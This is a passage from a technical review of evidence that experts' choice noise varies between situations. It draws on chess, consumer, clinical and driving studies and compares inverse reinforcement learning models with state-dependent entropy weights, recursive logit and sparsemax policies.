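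But the gaps may not be equal. A blunder that loses a won game against perfect play does less harm against an opponent who is likely to miss the refutation, and the algorithm's predictors include how easily the opponent could go wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that such blunders are harder to recognise, which would make the player's choices noisier. But a player who relied on the opponent's mistakes would also blunder more often, because less was at stake. When only one move was good, blunders were more frequent if the opponent could easily err in reply, as both explanations predict. When only one move was bad, the relationship reversed, and the reason is still an open question.

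Some positions recur thousands of times in the amateur games, so players of different strength can be compared on the same board. In several of the most frequent positions, stronger players did no better than weaker ones, and in several others they did worse. Haste does not seem to be the reason, because the pattern held among players who had at least ten seconds left and spent longer than the median of 0.735 seconds on the move. A hidden plan does not seem to be the reason either, because in the positions where stronger players did worse, the player had a forced win and could gain nothing by giving it up.

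If every player had one temperature, the less noisy player would do better in every position, so these positions contradict any model that sums up a player's reliability in a single number. They don't show that each position needs its own temperature, because stronger players may instead have learnt a rule that usually works but fails here. Anderson and colleagues compare the pattern to children who say "spoke" correctly, then learn to add "-ed" and start saying "speaked". If so, the stronger players have a false belief about value, which noise represents badly. A player with a false belief may choose a blunder every time, but a softmax on the true values never makes a blunder more likely than a good move, at any temperature.

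The cleanest comparison holds the board fixed and varies only the opponent's previous move, so the value gaps stay the same (apart from rare rules about repeated positions). In more than 10% of frequent positions, the error rate after the two most common previous moves differed by at least five percentage points, and in more than 1% by at least 20 points. But the comparison included previous moves that occurred as few as 50 times. With 50 games after each move and a true error rate of 5% in both cases, chance would produce a difference of five points or more about a quarter of the time. The 20-point differences are harder to attribute to chance, at least where blunders are rare. However, different players may reach the same position by different routes, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that the route may indicate which players understood the position. The differences would then come from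 pooling different players rather than from changes in one person's randomness.

### The same player in harder positions

*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) avoids much of the pooling problem by comparing moves by the same player within the same game. It uses more than 215,000 moves from around 3,600 in-person games between professional-level players. Its 2022 working version, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, covers only players rated at least 2500, the level required of a grandmaster. Both versions leave out each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often play from memory.

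The researchers used a chess program much stronger than any human to identify the best move in each position, and recorded whether the player played it. They controlled for the difference in value between the best and second-best moves, and for the time the player had left. They measured complexity by the number of positions the program had to examine to reach a fixed search depth.

Complexity mattered even with these controls. Doubling the program's workload was associated with a fall in the chance of finding the best move of about 2 percentage points in classical games (at least two hours), 3.6 points in rapid games (10 to 60 minutes) and 4.6 points in blitz (3 to 10 minutes). For comparison, widening the gap between the best two moves from zero to the value of one pawn raised the chance by about 14 points in classical games.

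This is probably the best evidence that experts' noise depends on the state, but it doesn't fully control for the values of the moves. Complex positions may simply contain more moves that are almost as good as the best one. A softmax with a single temperature predicts that experts will miss the best move more often when there are five such moves than when there is one, even if the gap to the second-best move is the same.

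Measuring value in pawns is also a problem, because equal gaps in pawns are not always equal gaps in what the player cares about. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite players in the computer age, points out that losing two pawns' worth of value is a serious blunder in a balanced position but irrelevant once the game is decided. Sunde and colleagues adjust the average success rate for positions that are clearly better or worse for the player, but this does not rescale the gap between the moves.

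Comparing players with themselves removes differences in general skill and style. It can't show that a player would choose differently if the same position came up again, because, as Sunde and colleagues observe, players rarely face exactly the same problem twice after the opening. A player who always mishandles one type of complex rook ending is consistent, but looks noisy when an analyst groups complex positions together.

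### Noise compared with which curve?

Whether noise varies depends on the rule that is supposed to hold when it doesn't. Regan (2024), in *Time and Difficulty*, presents a model that turns a chess program's values into a probability for every legal move. A softmax makes each probability a *multiple* of the best move's probability, p_i = p_1 exp(−gap_i/η). Regan found that this failed and made each probability a *power* of it instead. In the basic version,

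p_i = p_1^k, where k = exp(gap_i/η).

The full version transforms the gap with two skill parameters, one for sensitivity to small differences and one for avoiding large mistakes. It also adjusts for how good a move looks in a shallower search.

The choice of rule makes a large difference to the estimated randomness. Suppose a player has one good move and one inferior move, and chooses them 80% and 20% of the time. Now add a second, equally good move. Under the softmax, the inferior move's probability falls to 11%, and each good move remains four times as likely as the inferior one. Under Regan's basic rule, it falls to about 0.6%, and each good move becomes about 77 times as likely as the inferior one. If the player follows Regan's rule, an analyst who fitted a softmax would conclude that the extra move had cut the temperature by two thirds, although the player had not changed. Some apparent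 state-dependent noise may therefore come from using the wrong rule.

Regan can fit the skill parameters to any collection of moves and convert them into an Elo rating. If the model is right and skill is constant, the rating should not depend on which positions are in the collection. For players rated between 2000 and 2200 at a 2024 world team championship for seniors, the fitted rating was 2125 ± 40 overall, and it stayed within the margins of error whether the player was ahead, behind or level.

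The rating was much less stable when Regan sorted positions by *hazard*, the model's predicted loss for a typical player. Positions with at least 1.5 times the normal hazard gave a rating of 2255 ± 65, and those with at most half gave 1800 ± 180. A second chess program produced a similar difference. Players weren't just rushing the low-hazard positions, since they spent an average of 145 seconds on them and 151 on the most hazardous. They may concentrate harder when there is more to lose, or the curve may fit badly in low-hazard positions, which have either an obvious best move or many good ones.

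Sorting positions by how evenly matched the moves are gives clearer results. Regan's students measured this using only the program's values. The fitted rating was 2405 ± 100 where the moves were relatively distinct and 2000 ± 35 where they were closely matched, although hazard was close to average in both groups. Players therefore seem noisier among closely matched moves than the model's curve predicts. Regan also asks how to distinguish real features of human thinking from artefacts of the model, and the example with the extra move shows why that is hard.

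### The clock

Time pressure should be a good test of noise because it changes neither the board nor the result of perfect play. In the three-minute games that Anderson and colleagues studied, the blunder rate was nearly flat while players had more than about ten seconds left. At ten seconds, it ranged from about 5% for the strongest amateurs to 7.5% for the weakest. It rose to about 11% for everyone as the time left approached zero. The pattern was roughly the same among positions with the same share of blundering moves.

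In a position where half the moves are blunders, c is the odds of playing a good move. It is 19 at an error rate of 5% and 8.1 at 11%. If the difference in value between good moves and blunders is fixed, the temperature is proportional to 1/ln c, so running out of time raises the temperature by about 40% for the strongest amateurs and about 20% for the weakest.

Even here, the rewards are not quite constant. A player with one second left may lose by running out of time, so any immediate legal move may be worth more than a better move that takes too long. Adding the clock to the state would change the differences in value between moves as well as the noise.

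Comparing whole games played at different speeds avoids the worst of that problem. Regan estimates that the quality of play is 240 Elo points lower in 25-minute games than in classical games, and 575 points lower in five-minute games, with error margins of about 25 points. By the standard Elo formula, a side that is 575 points weaker should score about 3.5% against the stronger one. In classical games, the professionals studied by Sunde and colleagues were about 5 percentage points more likely to find the best move with an extra hour on the clock, for a given thinking time and complexity.

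Time pressure may also change what people deliberately choose. Carow and Witzig, in *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess*, studied World Cups from 2013 to 2023, where thinking time varied for reasons plausibly outside the players' control. They measured each move's strategic risk as well as its quality. Sunde and colleagues cite evidence that players prefer less risky moves when short of time. A player who switches to safer moves may choose the program's top-rated move less often without being any noisier. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, separate changes in consistency from changes in risk preference and changes in strategy. A model that lets only the temperature vary would count all three as noise.

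Comparing quick and slow moves doesn't show how thinking time affects accuracy, because players choose how long to think and move quickly when the right move is obvious. In the amateur endgames, 4% of nearly instant moves were blunders, compared with more than 8% of moves that took over three seconds. Regan found that seniors rated around 2100 played like a 3235-rated player on moves that took at most ten seconds, and like a 1460-rated player on moves that took five to ten minutes. Eight-year-olds at a world youth championship reached 2860 ± 245 on their quickest moves, about the level of the world's best player.

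Thinking time may help an analyst guess where an expert is unreliable. Sunde and colleagues found that each extra minute spent on a move in classical chess games was associated with a 1.8 percentage point lower chance of finding the best move, even after controlling for complexity, time left and the gap between the best two moves. They suggest that slow moves reflect difficulty that the player feels but the program doesn't measure. But players also took longer when the best two moves were closer in value, so a slow choice may indicate a small gap as well as high noise.

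### Shoppers, doctors and drivers

Economists have tested for state-dependent noise in consumers by letting the *scale* of a softmax model, the inverse of its temperature, change with the difficulty of the choice. In *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, Swait and Adamowicz measured complexity by entropy, which is high when the options are evenly matched. They also summed the entropy of earlier choices to measure the effort a person had already made. In six case studies, complexity significantly affected the variance of the random part of choice, in a way they considered consistent with limited mental capacity.

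The participants were consumers, so this is not evidence about experts. The value gaps were also estimated from the same choices as the noise. An ordinary softmax already predicts more random choices among evenly matched options, and finding any extra effect depends on assuming that the softmax has the right shape, which Regan rejects for chess. Swait and Adamowicz, in *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, focus on a different possibility, that people may change how they decide when a choice becomes complex. A shopper who starts comparing only prices can look noisy under a model in which every feature counts, even though the shopper is following a strict rule.

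Expert clinicians often disagree. In *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for states in which intensive-care staff treated similar patients differently. They used 11,739 records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Staff could give fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), both, or neither. A state was a "decision point" if at least two of these four options had each been chosen for at least 20 closely similar patients.

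The algorithm grouped the decision points into 33 clusters, the largest of which contained 117,730 of the 555,196 recorded steps used to build the model. Clinicians therefore disagree in some recognisable kinds of state and largely agree in others. This is the pattern that critics of a single temperature have in mind, but the study was not designed to measure noise. The threshold of 20 patients also makes common states more likely to qualify, because even an unusual treatment can reach 20 cases when there are enough similar records.

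The study also pools clinicians and does not control for how much better one treatment was than another. If fluids and vasopressors were equally good for some patients, even perfect doctors could split evenly between them. Pooled choices could look random if one doctor always preferred fluids and another always preferred vasopressors. Doctors may also know something that the record omits. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021), a study of IRL on similar patients, attributes the lack of a standard treatment to the many underlying causes of low blood pressure. Treatment in its records may depend on a cause not available to the model. Clinicians who discussed the clusters with Zhang and colleagues could say whether a recommendation made sense or might reflect a confounding factor.

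Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, raises the same difficulty. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) describes "huge variability in practice" where best practice is not established. If nobody knows which treatment is best, we can't tell whether two doctors who disagree faced a large or small value gap.

The evidence for drivers is weaker still. Bui and colleagues' taxi driver is a plausible example, but not a measured one. Travel times can show what a turn is worth partly independently of the driver's choices, but drivers also care about tolls, parking, familiar streets and, in a taxi, where the next customer may be. An analyst who estimates the value of these from the routes is again inferring the stakes from the behaviour. Large navigation logs also have the problem of pooling different drivers, unless they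 identify repeat trips by the same driver.

### How strong is the case for experts?

The studies differ most in who took part and how well the researchers knew the stakes:

| Study | Participants | Experts? | Were value gaps controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Online amateurs and top tournament players | The tournament players | Largely: solved results, but not the chance that the opponent errs |
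| Sunde and colleagues | Professional-level chess players | Yes | Partly: the best two moves only |
| Regan | Senior players rated 2000–2200, and eight-year-olds | The seniors are strong amateurs | Yes, but only if the assumed curve is right |
| Swait and Adamowicz | Consumers | No | No: estimated from the same choices |
| Zhang and colleagues | Intensive-care clinicians | Yes | No |

There is good evidence that chess experts become less reliable when time is short, and fairly good evidence that they are less reliable in complex positions than in simpler ones with similar value gaps. Rough calculations from amateur endgames suggest that temperature varies by a factor of up to about two, whereas the example of the invented drivers at X and Y required a factor of seven. Differences in stakes could explain part of the variation in the endgames. However, the endgame calculations average over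 many positions, so individual positions could differ more.

Greater skill lowers the overall error rate but does not seem to make noise constant across situations. The strongest amateurs lost the most accuracy as their time ran out, ending at about the same error rate as the weakest. Sunde and colleagues found no evidence that the link between slow moves and poor moves varied with a player's strength.

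State-dependent noise is plausible in experts outside chess, but the evidence for it is weak. Chess players share a known goal and see the whole board. Clinicians and drivers may have differing goals and may know things the analyst doesn't, so their behaviour could vary more between situations than chess players' behaviour does, even if their noise varied less.

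## How can a model give each state its own noise level?

The most direct way is to let the temperature depend on the state. Bui and colleagues assume that the expert maximises

E_π[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) − μ(s_t) ln π(a_t|s_t) ) ],

where the *entropy weight* μ(s) is positive and may differ from state to state. Ordinary MCE is the case in which μ(s) = η everywhere. Given the values of the next states, choosing the probabilities in one state is the MCE problem with μ(s) in place of η, so the solution has a familiar form:

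V(s) = μ(s) ln Σ_a exp( Q(s,a)/μ(s) )

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/μ(s) ), which is proportional to exp( Q(s,a)/μ(s) ).

When γ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution for any finite reward and positive weights, and a computer can find it by repeated substitution.

Three years earlier, Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had derived the same policy from a more general starting point. They replaced ln π in the causal entropy with ln G(π|s) and looked for functions G that still give a closed-form solution. Their conditions require G(p|s) = e^ν(s) p^μ(s), so ln G = ν(s) + μ(s) ln p. Here μ(s) is the entropy weight. The ν(s) term is subtracted from the objective on every visit to state s, whatever the expert does there, so it is effectively part of the reward. (The printed recursion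 omits this term because the proof assumes that G(pq) = G(p)G(q), which is true only if ν is zero.) Their example and experiments use G = p^μ(s), without ν.

The log-loss guarantee of MCE still holds, but with the loss weighted by state. The forecaster's loss is now −μ(s) ln π(a|s), so an action predicted with the same probability adds twice as much loss in a state with weight 2 as in a state with weight 1. The guarantee can't be used to choose the weights, because raising every weight always raises the weighted entropy. Estimating them from the data requires another principle, and both papers use maximum likelihood.

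### The same equations in route choice

Transport economists already had this recursion. In a *recursive logit* model, a driver chooses one road link after another, and each choice maximises the worth of the next link plus a random shock. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, multiplied the shock by a factor that depends on the link k where the driver now is:

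u(a|k) = v(a|k) + μ_k ε(a).

If the shocks ε are Gumbel-distributed, averaging over them gives exactly the equations above, without discounting or uncertainty about where a turn leads. The 2019 paper added uncertain transitions and the entropy derivation, and the 2022 paper added discounting and more flexible rewards. Tien Mai is an author of all three papers.

The economists wanted to account for overlapping routes, not to describe carelessness. With a single noise scale, the ratio of two routes' probabilities depends only on the rewards of those two routes, so closing a third route raises both probabilities in the same proportion. That is implausible if one of the two shares most of its length with the closed route. In a six-route example from the 2015 paper, three routes start on link a and three on link b, with noise scales of 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. Removing the most popular route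 through a raises the probabilities of the other two routes through a by 151% and those of the routes through b by 93%. A low μ_k here means that the routes onward from k are close substitutes.

Bui and colleagues interpret the same parameter as a driver's degree of rationality. We can't tell from the equations which interpretation is right. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity modelling, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) ask researchers to state which kind of correlation a model represents and whether it enters through utility, noise scale or something else. They also ask researchers to state what test would distinguish the model from one without that correlation.

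### Three routes, and three meanings of "noisier"

Both the 2015 and the 2019 papers illustrate the weight with a network of three equally good routes. In the 2019 version, a direct road costs the driver 5. The alternative is a shared road that costs 4 and ends at a fork, where two short streets each cost 1 and lead to the destination. Let every weight be 1 except μ, the weight on the choice at the fork. The value of reaching the fork is

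V(fork) = μ ln( 2 exp(−1/μ) ) = −1 + μ ln 2.

At the start, the shared road is therefore worth −5 + μ ln 2 and the direct road −5, so

probability of the direct road = 1 / (1 + 2^μ).

At μ = 1 this is 1/3, the same as under MCE, which treats the three routes as equally distinct. As μ approaches 0 it approaches 1/2, which Mai and colleagues find more reasonable when the two streets are so short that nobody would think of them as separate routes.

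The weight also means that improving one route can change how likely the others are relative to each other. Suppose μ = 0.5 and the cost of one of the two short streets falls from 4 to 0. The other street's route starts out as likely as the direct road and ends up about 0.35 times as likely (0.4 in the printed text). Under MCE the ratio would stay at 1.

The two streets at the fork are equally good, so the driver takes each half the time at any noise level. The weight affects only the earlier decision whether to go to the fork at all, and more drivers go there when the fork is noisier. At μ = 2, the direct road's share falls to 0.20.

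That makes sense if the noise consists of shocks to each street's value, which the driver sees on reaching the junction, because bigger shocks make having a choice more valuable. But it makes little sense if the noise consists of mistakes, because few people would go out of their way to reach a junction where they are more likely to choose badly.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, puts the state-dependence somewhere else. Lerner starts from the older maximum-entropy formula, in which the probability of a whole journey is proportional to exp(β × total reward), and moves β inside the sum:

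P(journey) ∝ exp( Σ β(s) r(s) ).

Halving β on the shared road reduces its cost from 4 to 2. The direct road's probability becomes 1/(1 + 2e²), or 0.06. β(s) changes how much road s counts in the decision to take it. It has no influence on the choice made at the end of s, even though the formula looks like a noise model, because the driver has already incurred the cost of s by then. A driver who dislikes the shared road half as much would behave identically, and Lerner accepts that the extra parameters are redundant when there is only one demonstrator. Lerner planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing a cooperative cooking game but did not run them. The only result is an informal one from a small grid-world, where the method recovered the parameters that generated the data.

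A third option, used in Bayesian IRL, is to apply noise only when the agent chooses an action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this model *Boltzmann rationality* and contrasts it with MCE. The driver plans as if there will be no noise later, so both options at the start are worth −5, and the direct road has probability 0.50 however noisy the fork is.

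| What "noisier at the fork" means | Direct road before | Direct road after |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy weight μ doubles | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Lerner's β halves on the shared road | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Noise doubles in the choice only, with ordinary planning | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Noise at the fork does not make any of these drivers avoid it. A driver will avoid it for that reason if one of the short streets has a reward of −3 instead of −1, so that a mistake there does more harm, and if the driver foresees the mistakes and counts them as pure loss. Raising μ from 1 to 2 then lowers the fork's value from −1.24 to −1.54 and raises the direct road's share from 0.56 to 0.63. If μ is instead an entropy weight in the same network, the same increase has the opposite effect, raising the fork's value from −0.87 to −0.37 and lowering the direct road's share from 0.47 to 0.35.

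*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* defends MCE as a model of people by arguing that a boundedly rational agent tends to avoid plans that are highly sensitive to mistakes, and that the entropy term roughly captures this. The argument works with a single temperature. At η = 1, for example, a fork with two good streets is worth more (−0.31) than a fork with one (−0.87). The argument doesn't extend to a temperature that rises in one place.

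### Separating the noise from the bonus

A result in the paper by Bui and colleagues explains why the weight attracts. They show that maximising weighted entropy is equivalent to maximising the reward

r(s,a) + μ(s) ln k,

where k is the number of actions, subject to a limit on the total weighted divergence from random choice. Raising μ(s) therefore does two things. It loosens the choice in state s, and it pays the expert for being there. In ordinary MCE with discounting and the same number of actions everywhere, the payment is the same in every state and cancels out. With weights that vary, it doesn't.

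An analyst who wants a higher μ(s) only to loosen the choice at s can subtract μ(s) ln k from the reward. This penalises the expert for departing from random choice instead of rewarding entropy, as though careful choice took effort. In the original network, the direct road's share is then 0.50 for every μ. When the streets have rewards of −1 and −3, the fork's value falls from −1.57 to −1.76 as μ rises from 1 to 2, so drivers avoid noise, as one would expect if noise represents mistakes. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) makes a related correction, lowering the value of a junction by κ ln k, where κ measures dislike of large choice sets. The paper contrasts this with the nested model, since κ shifts the level of the junction's value while μ changes its shape.

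Economists who model choices as nested restrict the weights further. In the standard nested logit, the shocks to complete routes exist before the driver sets out, and the noise at an upper level includes all the noise below it. *Learning Behavioral Parameters of Network Equilibrium Models from Aggregate Mobility Data* (2026) models travel choices as a hierarchy and states the rule that unobserved variance accumulates from the lower levels to the upper ones. A first choice with μ = 1 followed by a fork with μ = 2 violates this rule. The rule does not apply in the sequential reading, where the driver draws new shocks at each junction and later shocks can be larger. The 2015 paper reports a few links with scales above 1 and describes them as consistent with utility maximisation.

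### Fitting rewards and weights together

To fit the model, one searches for the reward parameters θ and weight parameters ψ that maximise the log-likelihood of the observed choices,

Σ ( Q(s,a) − V(s) ) / μ(s).

The 2015 paper calculates each state's weight from a few measured properties of the link, x_k, using μ_k = exp(ω·x_k), because estimating a separate weight for every state would need far too much data in a network of thousands of links. The exponential keeps the weight positive, and setting ω = 0 recovers the model with one noise scale. The 2019 paper suggests a plain weighted sum instead, which is simpler but can reach zero, where the policy is undefined.

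With weights, matching feature totals and maximising likelihood no longer give the same solution. Maximum likelihood now divides each discrepancy between model and expert by the weight of the state where it occurs, so discrepancies in noisy states matter less. At junctions X and Y, the right turn saves a minute, and the driver turns right 95% of the time at X and 60% at Y. If the weights are known to be 1 at X and 2 at Y, matching the driver's total of 1.55 minutes saved requires a time coefficient of 1.72. Maximum likelihood gives 2.02, and a driver modelled with that coefficient would save 1.62 minutes. Bui and colleagues justify their model with the matching problem but fit it by likelihood. That is reasonable, since a statistician would also trust noisy observations less, but the solution they use lacks the matching solution's worst-case guarantee.

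Their procedure first fits the reward with ψ = 0, which gives the MCE solution, then adjusts the reward and weights together from there by following the gradient. Changing a weight alters the value of every state from which the expert can reach an affected state, so the algorithm updates the derivatives of V alongside V. Because the search starts from the MCE solution, a working optimiser can only improve the fit to the training data, but it may stop at a local optimum near the MCE reward. Separately, the data may not determine the weights uniquely.

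Varying the noise scale also makes computation harder. With one noise scale and no discounting, the substitution z = exp(V/η) makes the value equations for a road network linear. With varying scales, each z has an exponent μ_a/μ_k, so the equations have to be solved by iteration. In the 2015 paper, about 100 iterations gave high precision when starting from the linear solution, compared with about 200 from a cruder starting point.

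Even in the linear case, some parameters make the state values diverge on a network with loops, which leaves the likelihood undefined and can end a fitting run. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025) avoid this in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* by optimising the state values along with the reward, with the Bellman equations as constraints. They prove that this makes the ordinary recursive logit a convex problem, so every local optimum is also a global one. Their extension to the nested model is exact only if the noise scales meet a monotonicity condition along the route.

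### The Borlänge trips

The main human test uses 1,832 car trips recorded in Borlänge, Sweden. The 2019 and 2022 papers describe the drivers as taxi drivers, while the 2015 paper, which uses the same sample, calls them only trips made by car. The reward in the two later papers depends on travel time, left turns, U-turns and a constant for each link. In the 2019 paper, the weight depends on the numbers of incoming and outgoing links and on *link size*, a measure of expected traffic that is high where many routes overlap. Mai and colleagues fitted the models to 80% of the trips and tested them on the rest:

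| | One temperature | Entropy weights |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, training trips | −2074.3 | −1988.8 |
| Log-likelihood, test trips | −566.4 | −523.4 |
| Average match with the driver's route | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Trips with at least a 90% match | 63.5% | 67.1% |

Bui and colleagues print the same eight numbers under different model names, so the two papers count as one result. The test gain of 43 log units is about 0.12 per trip. Overfitting can't explain it, because the models were not fitted to the test trips. But the weighted model also used link size and the link counts, which enter only the weights and were missing from the other model. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the improvement comes from letting noise vary or from the added information about where routes overlap.

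The 2015 paper had already separated the two by putting link size into the reward as well. It measured prediction error as the average negative log-likelihood per trip over 40 random test samples. The last two columns below divide the fitted coefficients for a left turn and for each extra link by the coefficient for travel time, to show what the drivers appear to want:

| Model | Extra parameters | Log-likelihood | Test error per trip | Left turn ÷ time | Extra link ÷ time |
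|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noise scale | 0 | −6303.9 | 3.392 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Varying noise scales | 3 | −6187.9 | 3.336 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Link size in the reward | 1 | −6045.6 | 3.252 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Both | 4 | −5952.0 | 3.204 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

One coefficient on link size improves the likelihood by 258, more than twice as much as three noise parameters do. So most of what a single-temperature model misses in Borlänge seems to be overlap, and a better reward feature captures it more cheaply. Varying noise still helps once link size is in the reward: the fit improves by another 94, far beyond chance, and the average test trip becomes about 5% more probable. (The likelihoods in the later papers are less than half as large per trip, for the same trips and similar features, and neither paper explains why.)

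Letting the noise vary between states barely changes the inferred reward. The estimated penalty for a left turn, measured in travel time, stays the same to two decimal places. The penalty for an extra link changes by 10 to 15%, less than it changes when link size is added to the reward. In this dataset at least, assuming a single temperature would have made little difference to the estimates of drivers' preferences about turns.

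The fitted weights also don't fit well with the idea that dense streets confuse drivers, because noise is lower on links with more traffic and at junctions with more exits. Each additional exit reduces the noise scale μ by about 9%. One possible explanation is that a softmax planner values a junction more for every exit it has. If real drivers don't, the model can shrink this bonus by lowering μ. The weight would then be correcting a planning assumption, even though it seems to measure how steady the driver is. Fitting the nested model with and without a choice-aversion term would be a simple way to check.

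### Simulated experts

The other tests use simulated experts, whose true noise is known and is sometimes zero. This raises a problem that the Borlänge trips don't.

In the 2019 grid-world, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid between opposite corners and receives a reward of −10 in every square except the last. Each intended move succeeds 80% of the time, and the expert follows the optimal policy exactly. Mai and colleagues generated 160 training journeys and 40 test journeys, and gave both the reward and the entropy weight one free parameter per square. The test log-likelihood improved from −533.1 with MCE to −241.9 with entropy weights. Both models had the same most likely path, so their matching scores were identical, averaging 87.8%. However, the weighted model assigned that path a probability of 8.0%, compared with 0.0% for MCE.

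An expert who never varies has no state-dependent noise to discover, so the weights must help in some other way, such as by making the policy sharper overall. MCE could have done that with larger rewards, but a rough calculation suggests that the optimiser failed to find them. At η = 1, the true reward penalises detours so heavily that the model would split its probability mainly between the two directions that lead towards the goal. An even split adds 0.69 nats of loss per move, so 40 journeys of about eleven moves each should give a total loss of about 300 nats at worst. The fitted MCE model could represent this reward exactly, yet its loss was 533. If the printed figures are natural logarithms of the probabilities of the intended moves, much of the improvement comes from a poorly fitted baseline.

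Bui and colleagues used two larger simulations. The first was Objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid whose rewards depend on nearby objects. They compared weighted and unweighted versions of two methods there. One was MaxEnt, the standard method with a linear reward, and the other models the reward as a flexible curve (a Gaussian process). They measured how much true reward each learned policy lost across eight random grids. The weighted versions were clearly better with 16 or fewer demonstrations and slightly better with more. The second simulation was a three-lane driving simulator, where the agent should drive fast except near police cars. The weighted versions again did better on the training roads, especially with few demonstrations. On new roads they had a modest advantage with one set of features and none with the other.

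This pattern is evidence against the idea that the weights captured real differences in noise. A wrong noise model produces an error that more data can't remove, so the advantage of the right one should persist as the sample grows, but here it shrank. Neither simulation, as described, makes the expert noisier in some states than in others. Bui and colleagues say that the weights help a linear method cope with a highly nonlinear true reward, which seems the more likely explanation. The score also measures the policy that the reward and weights produce together, so it can't show that the reward alone is right.

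### The adversarial version

For continuous control, Bui and colleagues add weights to two adversarial methods, GAIL and AIRL. In both, a *discriminator* learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner is trained to fool it. AIRL also extracts a reward f from the discriminator. These tests produced the largest gains, over five runs for the transfer tasks:

| Task | Method | Without weights | With weights |
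|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with moved wall | GAIL | −24.37 ± 11.82 | −7.40 ± 0.43 |
| Maze with moved wall | AIRL, state-only reward | −8.87 ± 0.79 | −8.82 ± 0.20 |
| Ant with two disabled legs | GAIL | 1.31 ± 7.67 | 14.29 ± 36.33 |
| Ant with two disabled legs | AIRL, state-only reward | 111.71 ± 18.35 | 298.09 ± 42.18 |
| Walker2d | GAIL | 288 ± 49 | 945 ± 568 |
| Walker2d | AIRL | 158 ± 22 | 1562 ± 945 |
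| HumanoidStandup | GAIL | 102,403 ± 16,027 | 105,345 ± 10,087 |
| HumanoidStandup | AIRL | 79,120 ± 27,524 | 143,589 ± 9,298 |

On a simpler reaching task, all four methods performed about equally well. The ant result for state-only AIRL is large compared with its spread, but several others are not. In another five runs, weighted GAIL could easily score below unweighted GAIL on the ant, and the spreads for Walker2d are about 60% of the average scores. The table for Walker2d and HumanoidStandup gives no expert scores, so readers can't tell whether any method imitated the expert well.

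There is a more basic difficulty with the AIRL results. The printed discriminator is

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + exp(μ(s)) π(a|s) ),

and the learner's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D). Substituting the first expression into the second gives

f − μ(s) − ln π(a|s).

The paper states that the result is f − μ(s) ln π(a|s), which would require the discriminator to contain π(a|s) raised to the power μ(s). The printed discriminator contains exp(μ(s)) π(a|s) instead, which gives the entropy term a weight of 1 in every state and makes μ(s) a penalty for being in state s. The discriminator depends on f and μ(s) only through their difference, so a reward network that can represent any function of the state could absorb μ(s). The paper's code may differ from the printed formula. If it doesn't, the AIRL gains come from an extra network that changes the course of training, and they are not evidence about state-dependent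 noise.

This affects the paper's only picture of learned weights, a map of the maze in which μ(s) is highest near the target. Bui and colleagues interpret this as the policy being more random in high-reward areas. Under the printed formula, the map would instead show where the extra penalty is largest. Even under the intended formula, a high weight near the target would partly be a reward for getting there.

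### Policies that rule actions out

Entropy weights keep the softmax, and with it a positive probability for every action. Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (2018), change the entropy itself. *Tsallis entropy*, in the form they use, is ½(1 − Σ_a π(a|s)²) in each state. Maximising reward plus α times this quantity gives the *sparsemax* policy,

π(a|s) = max( Q(s,a)/α − τ(s), 0 ),

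where the threshold τ(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Any action whose scaled value falls below the threshold has probability zero. With α = 1 and three actions worth 0, −0.3 and −2, the probabilities are 65%, 35% and 0. If the second action is worth −1.5 instead, the first has probability 1. The set of actions that the expert might take therefore differs between states, although α doesn't.

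With two actions, sparsemax gives the better action a probability of ½(1 + gap/α) until the gap reaches α, and 1 from then on. Equal gaps still give equal probabilities in every state, so this isn't strictly state-dependent noise, but it does change the curve against which such noise would be measured. At junctions X and Y, the noise levels must differ by a factor of 4.5 under sparsemax, compared with about seven under softmax. An analyst could also let α depend on the state. The bonus for visiting noisy states would then return in a milder form, because the entropy of a choice can't exceed ½, however many actions there are.

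If a model gives an action zero probability and the expert takes it even once, the whole log has a likelihood of zero, as with the perfect chooser. Lee and colleagues match feature totals instead of using likelihood. They also prove a worst-case guarantee for the *Brier score*, a squared-error penalty that stays finite when a forecaster rules out something that then happens.

For continuous actions, they trained a policy made of several bell curves and used sparsemax to set how many were active in each state. In a test with four goals and four obstacles, the policy learned to reach all four goals, as the expert did, while the softmax version and another method built for varied demonstrations missed some. Average reward was similar for all three methods, since an agent can score well by always heading for the same goal. The demonstrations came from a policy trained with the same kind of entropy,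 which may have favoured the sparsemax method. In tests on four simulated robots, with three runs each, the method beat the alternatives on three robots and tied on one.

*Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the two policies as members of one family with index q. Softmax is the limit as q approaches 1, and sparsemax is the case q = 2. As q increases further, the policy approaches one that always takes the best action.

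### Noise that varies with something else

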